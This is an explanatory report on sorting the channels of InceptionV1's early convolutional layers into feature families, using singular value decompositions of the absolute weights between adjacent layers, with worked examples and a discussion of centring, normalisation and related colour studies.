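# Finding groups of features in vision models from the weights between adjacent layers

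## What do the weights between two layers of a vision model record?

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the outputs are right. No programmer chooses the weights, and it is hard to tell from looking at them how the network does its job. Interpretability research tries to work that out. For networks that process images, much of this research runs pictures through the network and records which parts respond. A smaller body of work instead uses the weights between adjacent layers to sort features into groups. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of orange next to blue. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the move from studying single features to studying groups with a change of scale in anatomy.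 In their analogy, earlier studies had traced single small veins, and they wanted to know whether a network also has organs.

### What a convolutional layer computes

The vision models here are convolutional networks. The input image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of kernels (also called filters), which are small blocks of weights. To apply a kernel, the computer multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in one patch of the image, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the kernel to the next position and repeats the calculation. The sums form a new grid, with high values where the patch matches the pattern in the kernel.

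Such a grid, which holds the output of one detector at every position in the image, is called a channel. A layer with 64 kernels produces 64 channels, and the next layer takes these as its input in place of red, green and blue. Much of the literature calls a channel a "neuron", and this report uses the two words interchangeably.

In symbols, let a[x, y, i] be the value of input channel i at position (x, y). The layer computes, for each output channel j,

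z[x, y, j] = b[j] + Σ W[u, v, i, j] · a[x+u, y+v, i],

where the sum runs over all offsets (u, v) inside the kernel and over all input channels i. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative result with zero, so that the layer passes on max(z, 0). Without some step of this kind, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear operation.

Many networks apply batch normalisation between the sum and the ReLU. During training, this step subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images, divides by the channel's spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the averages and spreads are constants, so the step multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. Anyone who reads the weights has to allow for this, since a channel with small raw weights can still have large values after the rescaling.

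The weights W between two layers form a four-dimensional array. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) lists its dimensions as relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. For each pair of input and output channels, the array contains a small grid of numbers that describes how the first channel feeds the second. A positive number means that activity in the input channel at that offset excites the output channel, and a negative number means that it inhibits it. An artificial network's model file contains the strength and sign of every connection, whereas neuroscientists who map the wiring of a brain usually learn only which cells connect.

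### InceptionV1 and its first five layers

Most work on reading weights in this way has used InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered it in that year's ImageNet competition, where the task was to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. It has 22 layers with weights and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. It is old and small by current standards, but researchers know its parts unusually well and still use it as a test case, as in Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025).

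The first five layers contain 1,056 channels. The names in the table are the ones interpretability researchers use, and the sizes come from Szegedy and colleagues.

| Layer | Kernel size | Input channels | Output channels | Examples of what the channels detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 3 | 64 | edges and stripes, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 64 | edges regardless of which side is dark, colour contrasts, hatching |
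| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 64 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 192 | 256 | small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 256 | 480 | object boundaries, larger curves, fur, small heads |

The two "mixed" layers consist of parallel branches that do not feed into one another before the network joins their outputs. Some layers are separated by a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a channel. Pooling shrinks the grid but does not mix channels, so the weights after pooling still pair each channel of one layer with each channel of the next.

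The kernels of conv2d1 cover a single position, so the array of weights between conv2d0 and conv2d1 has the shape [1, 1, 64, 64]. It is a square table of 4,096 numbers, one for each pairing of a conv2d0 channel with a conv2d1 channel. The array between conv2d1 and conv2d2 is much larger, with 110,592 numbers.

### What the early channels detect

Two families of features dominate the first layer of InceptionV1 (conv2d0), as they do in practically every vision model trained on natural images. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary, gives their combined share of the layer as 85%.

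The larger family consists of Gabor filters, which detect stripes or edges of one orientation and one width. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, count 28 of them among the 64 channels. Gabor filters differ in angle, phase and spatial frequency. Phase determines which side of the edge has to be dark and which light. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour alternates across the pattern the filter responds to. In a portrait, a knitted jumper and strands of hair have high spatial frequency, while a blurred wall behind the sitter has low spatial frequency.

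The second family consists of colour-contrast detectors, which respond when one colour lies on one side of the patch and a roughly complementary colour on the other. Dey and colleagues list green against purple, orange against blue, green against red, and blue against red. These detectors tend towards low spatial frequency, so they respond to broad areas of colour rather than fine stripes. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, and its filters in both families look messier than those of later models, perhaps because the training signal reached the first layers only weakly. A later version of the network in Google's TF-Slim code library includes batch normalisation.

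Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs of opposite sign, where one has positive weights and the other has negative weights in the same places. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) measured this in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*. For each filter, they found the one most nearly opposite to it and computed the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In the first layer, the similarities centred on a clearly negative value, while random filters had a mean only slightly below zero. In deeper layers, the centre was closer to zero.

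Shang and colleagues attribute the pairs to the ReLU. When a filter's pattern appears in an image with light and dark swapped, the filter produces a negative sum. The ReLU sets that sum to zero, and the information is lost unless a second filter of opposite sign picks it up. To test this, they replaced the ReLU in the lower layers with a step that passes on both max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and the pairs no longer formed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a network with this step and half the filters misclassified 9.44% of test images on average, against 10.20% for the ordinary network. So the pairing looks like a workaround for the ReLU, and the second filter of a pair carries no new kind of information.

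The next layer recombines the pairs in its complex Gabor detectors, which respond to an edge of a given orientation largely regardless of its exact position or which side is dark. Each detector has positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of a pair. Suppose one member gives the sum +5 at a dark-to-light edge and its opposite gives −5. After the ReLU, these become 5 and 0. At a light-to-dark edge, they become 0 and 5. A channel that adds the two with equal weight receives 5 either way, because max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|. Real pairs are only approximately opposite, so the channel's input still varies somewhat with phase.

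The weights also show that the two members of a pair are closely related, since both feed the same complex Gabor detectors in the next layer, even though their pixel patterns are as different as two filters' patterns can be.

### Why the later weights are not pictures

Each kernel in the first layer, conv2d0, is a 7 by 7 grid with three numbers per cell, one each for the red, green and blue input channels, so its weights can be displayed directly as a small colour image. A Gabor filter looks like a striped patch, and a colour-contrast detector looks like two blots of colour.

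This fails in every later layer. A kernel in conv2d2 has 64 numbers per cell, each of which is the weight of an earlier channel rather than a colour, and can't be interpreted without knowing what that channel detects. The kernels in conv2d1 are 1×1, so a picture of one would be a single pixel with 64 components. *Visualizing Weights* describes a partial remedy, which is to compress the input channels to three components and show those as red, green and blue. The resulting images show that the weights have an orderly spatial structure, but not what the structure is for.

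Researchers therefore first label the channels by other means, chiefly feature visualisation, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes in detail. This method starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly alters it to increase one channel's response, until the image shows a pattern that the channel responds to strongly. Once each channel has such an image, researchers can interpret a weight as a relation between two patterns, for instance that small curves of one orientation excite a detector for larger curves of the same orientation.

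### Families sorted by hand

On this basis, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that features and the weights between them can be studied one at a time. They used the word "family" for a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as curves in different orientations. In the same year, Olah and several of his co-workers sorted all 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families by hand. Conv2d0 had only Gabor filters, colour contrast and a remainder. Conv2d1 had low-frequency detectors, Gabor filters, complex Gabors, colour contrast, multicolour, single colour, hatching and a remainder, and mixed3b had more than a dozen families.

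They called the families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real but regarded many others as categories of convenience, and they noted that they had spent only a few minutes on some channels. One of their open questions was whether the families reflect fundamental clusters among the features or an otherwise arbitrary sorting that people find helpful.

Dey and colleagues took a step towards an automatic answer, using the network's activity rather than its weights. They ran a million ImageNet images through the network, recorded the values of all channels at one random position in each image, and used four standard statistical methods to find the main directions in which those values vary. They first tested the methods on an artificial bank of Gabor filters, where they knew the right answer, and only independent component analysis recovered frequency, angle and phase. It also recovered these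 three, along with the four colour contrasts, when applied to conv2d0 and conv2d1. The agreement with the hand-made families is encouraging but not independent, because Dey and colleagues took their list of expected dimensions from those families and then judged by eye whether each had turned up. They themselves warn of confirmation bias.

Some channels also fit no category, such as channel 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and his co-workers could not classify. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later decomposed the channel's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activity using a few features from a long learned list. Gorton found brightness gradients of several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns in the channel. Such mixed channels, called polysemantic, occur even in the second layer and are a problem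 for any method that treats one channel as one feature.

### The idea to be tested

The order of the channels within an ordinary layer carries no information. Swapping channels 5 and 40, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. Any internal organisation in the layer must therefore lie in the pattern of connections.

Voss, Goh and colleagues proposed looking for families of related channels in the weights between adjacent layers. Each channel has a profile, the list of its connection strengths to every channel in the next layer. Channels that do related jobs should have similar profiles because they feed into the same later detectors. Gabor filters, for example, should connect mainly to detectors that use edges, and colour-contrast detectors mainly to detectors that use colour. Likewise, later channels that do related jobs should have similar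 connections from the earlier layer. Sorting channels by the similarity of their profiles should therefore reveal the families without using images or having a person decide which channels belong together.

This may not work so neatly. Most weights in a network are small, and *Visualizing Weights* says nobody knows how much of the computation depends on these small weights, which could blur the profiles. The hand-made families also group Gabor filters for vertical edges with those for horizontal edges, but the two feed different complex Gabors, so their profiles may differ. Weights may well reveal broad divisions, such as edges against colour, but miss or split the finer families. Agreement with the hand-made families would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Olah and his co-workers looked at each channel's incoming and outgoing weights when they drew up the families.

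## How does a singular value decomposition of the weights sort features into groups?

Comparing connection profiles pair by pair is laborious, since the 64 channels of conv2d0 alone form 2,016 pairs. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues instead used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table of numbers down into patterns over its rows and columns. They took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers, decomposed the resulting table and plotted the channels of each layer as points. Channels with similar connections tend to land close together. In *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014), Denton, Zaremba and colleagues had already used SVD and filter clustering to compress convolutional layers and make them run about twice as fast.

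### Building the table of connection strengths

The SVD needs a matrix with one row for each channel of the earlier layer and one column for each channel of the later layer. A convolutional layer instead has a small grid of weights, called a kernel slice, for each pair of input channel i and output channel j. So the first step is to reduce each slice to a single number that measures how strongly i feeds j.

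The kernels between conv2d0 and conv2d1 are 1×1, so each slice is one weight and its absolute value is enough. Larger kernels call for a norm, which measures the overall size of a set of numbers. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, while the L2 norm adds up the squares and takes the square root. Compared with the L2 norm, the L1 norm gives a larger value to a slice whose weight is spread over many entries. Nine weights of 1 have an L1 norm of 9 and an L2 norm of 3, whereas a single weight of 3 among zeros has a norm of 3 on both. The choice may not matter much in practice. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used the L1 norm to study whether whole networks divide into groups, then tried L2 and found essentially similar results.

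Adding up the signed weights would not work, because positive and negative weights could cancel and hide a strong connection. For example, InceptionV1 has high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and a smooth area on the other. *Visualizing Weights* explains that fine-texture channels usually excite such a detector on one side and inhibit it on the other.

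Networks with batch normalisation need a correction as well, because that step multiplies the sum of each output channel j by a fixed number, γ[j]/s[j]. Here s[j] is the channel's standard deviation from training and γ[j] is the learned scale. The effect is the same as multiplying every weight into channel j by that number. Filan and colleagues therefore divide the weights by the standard deviation and multiply them by γ. The connection-strength matrix then has the entries

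|W|[i, j] = (|γ[j]| / s[j]) · ‖W[·, ·, i, j]‖,

where the double bars stand for the chosen norm. The trained model includes all of these numbers, so the correction requires no images. The original InceptionV1 does not need it, but Voss, Goh and colleagues took their ImageNet example from the TF-Slim version, which has batch normalisation. They do not mention whether they corrected for it.

### What dropping the signs gains and loses

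Voss, Goh and colleagues wanted to know which neurons connect to which, regardless of whether the connection excites or inhibits. Suppose two conv2d0 filters have opposite pixel patterns. A complex Gabor detector has positive weights from both, so the filters' weight profiles agree at that detector with or without signs. But a conv2d1 channel that distinguishes a dark-to-light edge from a light-to-dark one may have a positive weight from one filter and a negative weight from the other. Across two such channels, the filters might have the profiles (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). These are exact opposites, although both filters connect to the same channels with the same strengths. Taking absolute values turns both profiles into (0.8, 0.6).

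The problem with discarding the signs of the weights is easiest to see in the black-and-white detectors of mixed3a. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that almost all the large weights into its example of such a detector are negative and come from colour features. The detector computes roughly "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or ...)". Its column in |W| looks like that of a colour detector, so the SVD will group it with the colour channels because they share inputs, even though it detects the absence of colour.

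The norm also discards the position of each weight. A high-low frequency detector with the texture on the left and one with the texture on the right have mirrored kernel slices, which have the same norm. This helps with finding families, because the two detectors belong together, but |W| can't separate features that differ only in the spatial arrangement of the same inputs.

In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) keep both the signs and positions of the weights by unfolding them into a matrix with one row for each output channel and one column for each combination of input channel and offset. For conv2d2, with 64 input channels and 3×3 kernels, the matrix would have 192 rows and 576 columns. Its input-side singular vectors are patterns over a whole patch, and they use the strongest ones to identify the features that matter most to the network. The method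 is less suited to sorting channels, because each input channel of conv2d2 would have nine entries in every input-side singular vector and so no single position on an axis.

### What the decomposition returns

The SVD writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

|W|[i, j] = σ₁ · u₁[i] · v₁[j] + σ₂ · u₂[i] · v₂[j] + ...

Each left singular vector u has one entry per input channel, and each right singular vector v has one entry per output channel. The singular value σ gives the strength of the pattern, and the patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. Every vector has length 1. Two different left vectors are always at right angles, so the products of their matching entries add up to zero, and the same is true of the right vectors. Keeping only the first few terms of the sum gives the closest approximation to |W| possible with that many patterns.

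To draw the plot, one uses the entries as coordinates. Input channel i goes to the point (u₁[i], u₂[i]), and output channel j goes to (v₁[j], v₂[j]) in a separate plot. The two plots are linked by the equation

σₖ · uₖ[i] = Σⱼ |W|[i, j] · vₖ[j].

An input channel's position on an axis is the sum of the positions of the output channels it feeds, each weighted by connection strength. An input channel that feeds mostly channels on the positive side therefore ends up on the positive side too, which is how the decomposition matches a group of input channels to a group of output channels.

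Two channels with identical profiles must land on the same point. The converse is less certain, because the squared distance between the profiles of channels i and i′ is

Σₖ σₖ² · (uₖ[i] − uₖ[i′])²,

with one term for every pattern, and a flat plot has room for only two. Channels that look close together may be far apart on an axis that the plot leaves out. The plot also gives both axes the same scale, although differences along the stronger pattern count for more in the true distance. Voss, Goh and colleagues hedge accordingly: in their caption, closeness means that neurons *likely tend* to connect to similar neurons.

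### A worked example

In a simple example, the weights connect four input channels to four output channels. In each layer, channels 1 and 2 respond to colour, and channels 3 and 4 respond to black-and-white patterns.

| Input channel | Output 1 (colour) | Output 2 (colour) | Output 3 (black-and-white) | Output 4 (black-and-white) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (colour) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
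| 2 (colour) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 (black-and-white) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 (black-and-white) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

This table is symmetric, so its left and right singular vectors are the same. This keeps the arithmetic short, but the two sets of vectors will differ for real weights.

| Singular value | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
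| 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

All the entries of the leading singular vector are positive. The second singular vector is positive for the colour channels and negative for the black-and-white ones, so its signs sort the channels into these two groups.

The leading pattern gives a rough estimate of each connection based on how strong the channels are, and the second corrects it, upwards within a group and downwards between groups. For the connection from colour channel 1 to black-and-white channel 3, the leading pattern gives 1.86 × 0.62 × 0.33, or about 0.39. The second pattern subtracts about 0.24 and the third subtracts the remaining 0.05, which leaves the true value of 0.1. For the connection from colour channel 1 to colour channel 1, the leading pattern gives 0.72 and the second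 adds 0.13.

A two-dimensional plot can also hide differences between channels. In the example, channels 1 and 2 have the same coordinates on the first two axes, but their profiles differ by 0.1 in every entry, and that difference is entirely in the third pattern. Little is lost here because the first two patterns account for 99% of the sum of the squared entries. That share could be much lower in a real 64-by-64 matrix, and Voss, Goh and colleagues do not report singular values for their plots.

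### Why the leading vector mostly measures strength

The leading vector has one sign throughout because |W| has no negative entries. One way to compute the vector is to start with the number 1 for every output channel and multiply by |W|. This gives each input channel its total connection strength, which in the example is 2.0, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.6. The next steps carry the numbers back and forth between the output and input channels through the same connections, with occasional rescaling to keep them manageable. No step can produce a negative number, and the numbers converge to the leading singular vector.

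In the example, the ratio between a colour channel and a black-and-white channel starts at 1.25, the ratio of the row totals. It rises to 1.45 and then 1.59 over the next two multiplications, and settles at 1.87. The leading vector therefore reflects each channel's total strength, with a further increase for channels whose partners are also strong.

The general result is the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Perron proved in 1907 for matrices with only positive entries and Frobenius extended to non-negative ones in 1912. *What Is the Perron Frobenius Theorem* (2021) explains that the largest eigenvalue of a non-negative square matrix has an eigenvector without negative entries. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor.) The right singular vectors of |W| are the eigenvectors of |W|ᵀ|W|, and the left ones are the eigenvectors of |W||W|ᵀ. Both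 of these matrices are square and non-negative, so *Improved SVD-based Initialization for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization using Low-Rank Correction* (2018) can apply the theorem to the leading pair of singular vectors. The theorem guarantees only that this pair can be chosen without negative entries, because flipping the signs of both vectors leaves their product unchanged.

How much the leading vector shows about groups depends on whether the groups differ in strength. Suppose the black-and-white block of the example were as strong as the colour block, with entries of 0.9 and 0.8. The leading vector would then be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which does not distinguish the groups. The second vector would be (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which separates them by sign.

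The leading left vector can even suggest the wrong groups. If we keep the two blocks equal and double all the weights out of input channels 1 and 3, it becomes (0.63, 0.32, 0.63, 0.32), which pairs a colour channel with a black-and-white one just because both have larger weights. The second vector is about (0.64, 0.31, −0.64, −0.31), and its signs still separate the groups correctly.

However, if the groups have no connections between them, each can have its own singular vector. When the cross-connections in the original table are set to zero, the leading vector is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). *The uncovering of hidden structures by Latent Semantic Analysis* describes the same behaviour in tables of words and documents, where each separate block appears as a set of non-zero entries with the same sign. Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so the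 leading vector usually reflects overall strength and the later ones contrast one set of channels with another.

### Centring and normalising

Several methods can reduce the effect of channel strength. The simplest is centring, which means subtracting each column's average before the decomposition. In the original example, this changes the leading left vector to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which separates the two groups. However, centring does not completely remove differences in strength. In the version with two doubled channels, the leading vector now separates the groups, with a singular value of 2.22, but the next vector, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), separates strong channels from weak ones, with a singular value of 1. Someone who plotted these two vectors might look for a property of images to explain the second axis, when it reflects only channel strength.

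Normalising deals with strength more directly. Zha, He and colleagues (2001), in *Bipartite Graph Partitioning and Data Clustering*, worked out the method for grouping documents and the words in them, which is mathematically the same problem. They divide each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column totals. The first pair of singular vectors then always consists of the square roots of the totals, with a singular value of exactly 1, and can be discarded. The second pair separates the groups, and dividing it by the square roots of the totals gives the coordinates. On the version with the doubled channels, this puts the strong and weak members of each group within 2% of each other on the axis, whereas the plain SVD put them at 0.64 and 0.31.

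Zha and colleagues also show that correspondence analysis, an older statistical technique, leads to the same vectors. It starts by subtracting from each entry the value expected from the totals alone. In the original table, the expected value for the connection from colour channel 1 to colour channel 1 is 2.0 × 2.0 / 7.2, or 0.56, and the actual value is 0.9. From colour channel 1 to black-and-white channel 3, the expected value is 0.44 and the actual value is 0.1. The differences show which channels connect more or less strongly than their totals would suggest, which is the information needed to find families.

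A third remedy is to rescale the points instead of changing the matrix. *Randomized spectral co-clustering for large-scale directed networks* (2020) describes a procedure that rescales every point to distance 1 from the origin before grouping, and treats this step as essential when some members of a network have far more connections than others. In the version with the doubled channels, the two colour channels are at (0.63, 0.64) and (0.32, 0.31). They are far apart but lie in almost the same direction from the origin, so they nearly coincide after rescaling. Readers of a plot of an uncentred |W| should therefore compare directions as well as distances.

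Voss, Goh and colleagues do not make clear in *Branch Specialization* whether they centred or normalised the weights before the SVD. The main text describes an SVD of the absolute weights and mentions neither step. However, the contribution notes call the experiment "weight PCA", and principal component analysis (PCA) normally begins by subtracting averages. The question matters because they label the axis of their leading vector "color?".

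If they centred the matrix, that axis can put colour channels on one side and black-and-white channels on the other because the two have different partners. If they did not, all the entries on the axis have the same sign, and the two kinds of channel are separated by their strength, as 0.62 and 0.33 are in the worked example. Partners would then matter only to the extent that strong channels feed other strong channels, so the separation would be weaker evidence that colour and black-and-white features form separate families. Recomputing the decomposition from the TF-Slim weights, with and without centring, would show which version matches the published plot.

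### Axes can turn, and they are not groups

Even setting strength aside, naming a single axis is risky. When two singular values are equal, the SVD is not unique, because rotating the two left vectors within their plane and the two right vectors by the same angle leaves the sum of their contributions to the weights unchanged. When the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can cause a large rotation. For example, if two patterns have strengths of 1.00 and 0.98, adding a cross-connection of 0.01 between them in both directions turns the axes by 22.5 degrees. With strengths of 1.00 and 0.50, the same change turns them by about one degree.

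Such a rotation does little harm if the plot includes both patterns, because the points keep their arrangement and only the axis labels become wrong. An axis labeled "frequency" might then show a mixture of frequency and something else. The rotation does more harm if the plot includes only one of the patterns, because it then shows an arbitrary mixture of the two.

Near-ties are to be expected whenever there are more than two groups. Three equally strong and equally separate groups, A, B and C, produce one leading vector and two contrasts with the same singular value. One valid pair of contrasts compares A with B, and then A and B together with C. Another compares B with C, and then B and C together with A. No vector corresponds to a single group, but the three clusters are clearly visible in the plane of the two contrasts.

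The SVD also gives each channel a position on a continuous scale rather than assigning it to a group, so somebody has to decide where one group stops and the next begins. In their derivation, Zha and colleagues start from a true division, in which every channel has one of two fixed values, and look for the division that keeps most of the connection strength inside the groups. Finding the best division exactly is NP-complete, as *Randomized SVD Approximations for Spectral Co-Clustering of Word-Document Matrices* (2026) points out, so no known method is fast enough for large tables in general. Zha and colleagues therefore let the values vary freely, which turns the task into an SVD but means the resulting values must be cut into groups. They either cut at zero or try evenly spaced cut points and keep the best. A common alternative is k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen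 number of centres and moves the centres until they stop moving.

All these methods will produce groups even when the channels form a smooth series. Suppose the filters in a layer range from high to low frequency without a gap, and each feeds later channels of similar frequency. The SVD would give a strong frequency axis, and a cut at zero would divide the filters into "high" and "low". But a filter just above the cut would have more in common with one just below it than with those at the far end of its own group. Only a gap in the filters' positions along the axis supports a claim of separate groups.

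The signs of a vector's entries don't show that the features form real groups either. If every entry of the leading vector is positive, every later vector must have both positive and negative entries to be at right angles to it. Even a matrix of random positive numbers therefore has a second vector that splits into positive and negative entries.

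## What groupings appear between the first two layers?

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues set out to explain why AlexNet, whose first layers are split into two branches, reliably develops Gabor filters in one branch and colour detectors in the other. They suspected that ordinary networks have the same division and that the branches only make it visible. If so, the first two layers of an unbranched network might contain two subgraphs, one for colour and one for black-and-white patterns, connected by relatively small weights.

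To test the idea, they took two copies of InceptionV1, whose first and second convolutional layers have no branches. One copy, the TF-Slim version, was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other was trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of place. For each copy, they decomposed |W| and plotted the channels of both layers.

In both copies, the first axis separates colour features from black-and-white ones. Gabor filters and colour features lie far apart in the first layer, which Voss, Goh and colleagues take to mean that they tend to connect to different features in the next. The second axis appears to follow spatial frequency. All four plots label the axes "color?" and "frequency?", but in the text only the frequency interpretation is tentative.

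Olah, one of the co-authors, later wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that he preferred this result to the branches because it arranges neurons along several axes, whereas two branches can only divide them in two. He called it a small experiment, but hopes for maps of this kind in networks with far too many features to study one at a time.

### What the published result leaves open

Voss, Goh and colleagues give no singular values, so it is unclear how much of the connection pattern the two axes capture. Interpreting those values would also require a baseline. If we fill a 64-by-64 table with the absolute values of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, random matrix theory predicts that the leading pattern will account for about 65% of the sum of the squared entries, because no entry is negative. The second singular value will be a little under a fifth of the first, so a second pattern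 has to be clearly stronger than that to be meaningful. (In the four-channel example above, the second value was 61% of the first.) The gap between the second and third values also matters because it determines how stable the "frequency" axis is.

Trained weights don't follow a bell curve exactly, and a few very large ones can produce a strong pattern by chance. A shuffled control accounts for this by randomly rearranging the table's entries many times, running the SVD on each shuffled table, and counting how often the second pattern is as strong as the real one. But shuffling also evens out the channels' total strengths, so the real table's second pattern could be stronger just because some channels are stronger than others. A stricter control would keep the row and column totals fixed, changing only which channels connect strongly to each other. This would help with the centring problem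 by showing how much of the colour axis comes from strength alone.

The separation between colour and black-and-white has not been quantified either. This would be easy to do for the first layer, where the weights apply directly to red, green and blue. Denton and colleagues decomposed each first-layer filter separately, as a matrix with one row per colour and one column per pixel, and found that a single colour direction per filter approximates the weights well. The angle between this direction and grey could serve as a colour score, with 0 degrees for a filter that weights red, green and blue equally and 90 for one that sets red against green in equal amounts. The separation could then be measured by comparing every coloured filter with every grey one and counting how often the coloured filter lies further towards the colour end of the axis. This would happen in about half the pairs by chance,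 and in all of them if the separation were perfect. A histogram of the filters' positions on the axis would show whether there is a gap between the two kinds or a gradual transition.

A more direct test of the guess about subgraphs, which doesn't need an SVD, is to measure the share of total connection strength that runs between colour channels and black-and-white channels. In the worked example, this share is one sixth. It would be one half if the two groups were the same size and connection strength didn't depend on group. A colour axis can come first even when the share is close to one half, as long as nothing else in the table varies more.

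Finally, the experiment covers only two models, both copies of InceptionV1, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365. The Places365 copy is the best control in the experiment because it shows that the colour axis doesn't depend on ImageNet's categories. But one copy per dataset can't show how much the result varies between training runs. Training ten copies from different random starts would show whether colour always comes first and whether the second axis is stable. Testing other architectures would show whether the result depends on the 1×1 kernels in InceptionV1's second convolutional layer.

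No one seems to have published a direct replication. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) uses the term but studies networks with built-in branches, and Bozoukov studied the branches of InceptionV1's later layers.

### Colour in early layers, measured in other ways

Other researchers have measured how early layers respond to colour by showing images to the network. This can show whether a network has distinct kinds of channel, which the SVD result depends on, but not whether those kinds connect most strongly to different channels in the adjacent layer.

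In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) measured the colour selectivity of channels in VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For each channel, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activate it most, giving more weight to stronger responses. They then found the main direction in which the colours of this average image vary and measured its angle to the grey axis. Dividing the angle by 90 degrees gives an index from 0, for a channel that ignores colour, to 1, for one that responds to a specific colour. By this measure, 40% of the channels in the first layer and 30% in the second are colour selective, against about 20% in the deeper layers. Converting a subset of ImageNet to greyscale raised the share of images for which the network's top guess was wrong from 27.5% to 51.1%.

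Colour-selective channels are a large minority in both layers. The index can miss some of them because patches of many different colours average to grey. A channel that responds to any strong colour would therefore score as if colour had no effect on it.

In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019) adapted a different test, used by physiologists, to artificial networks. A channel is spectrally opponent if uniform patches of some hues raise its response above its response to a black image and patches of other hues lower it below that level. It is spatially opponent if some greyscale gratings raise its response above that level and others lower it below, and double opponent if it is both. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 whose second layer was a bottleneck of 1 to 32 channels, a simple model of the optic nerve's limited capacity.

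*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) extended this to 2,490 networks in nine settings. In the networks with the narrowest bottlenecks, almost every bottleneck channel was double opponent. More generally, most colour-opponent channels were also spatially opponent. This fits poorly with the idea that the early layers contain separate channels for edges and colour.

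Part of the conflict may come from the bottleneck. A layer with only two or four channels has to carry several kinds of information in each, whereas the first two layers of InceptionV1 have 64 channels each. The test is also very sensitive, because Harris and colleagues deliberately set no minimum size for a response. A first-layer filter's response to a uniform patch depends only on the sum of its weights for each colour. If the red weights of an edge filter add up to 0.01 and the green ones to −0.01, the filter counts as colour opponent, even if it responds almost only to brightness edges in photographs. The filters counted as colour opponent could therefore differ greatly in how colour opponent they are, which an axis of the SVD would show. The counts do suggest that "colour" and "black-and-white" are the ends of a scale and not two exclusive types.

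A third approach analyzes the network's response as a whole rather than individual channels. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to restore photographs that they had blurred and corrupted with noise. They approximated one network's entire response with a single matrix M (output ≈ M × input), fitted to 130,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The approximation captured about 94% of the energy of the response to natural images. They then computed the eigenvectors of M, which are the patterns that M changes only in strength.

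These patterns are waves of various frequencies that vary either in brightness or along one of two colour directions, pink to green and yellow-orange to blue. The brightness patterns are the strongest. The range of frequencies that passes through the network differs markedly between brightness and colour, much as it does in human vision, which resolves fine detail mainly through brightness. The network learned these three directions from ordinary red, green and blue values.

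All three approaches indicate that early processing treats colour differently from brightness. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) similarly found a few opponent colour directions in the early stages and a strong entanglement of colour with shape in the deeper layers. The evidence is mixed on whether single channels specialise, and there is no evidence in these studies on whether colour channels feed other colour channels.

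### Are colour and frequency separate axes?

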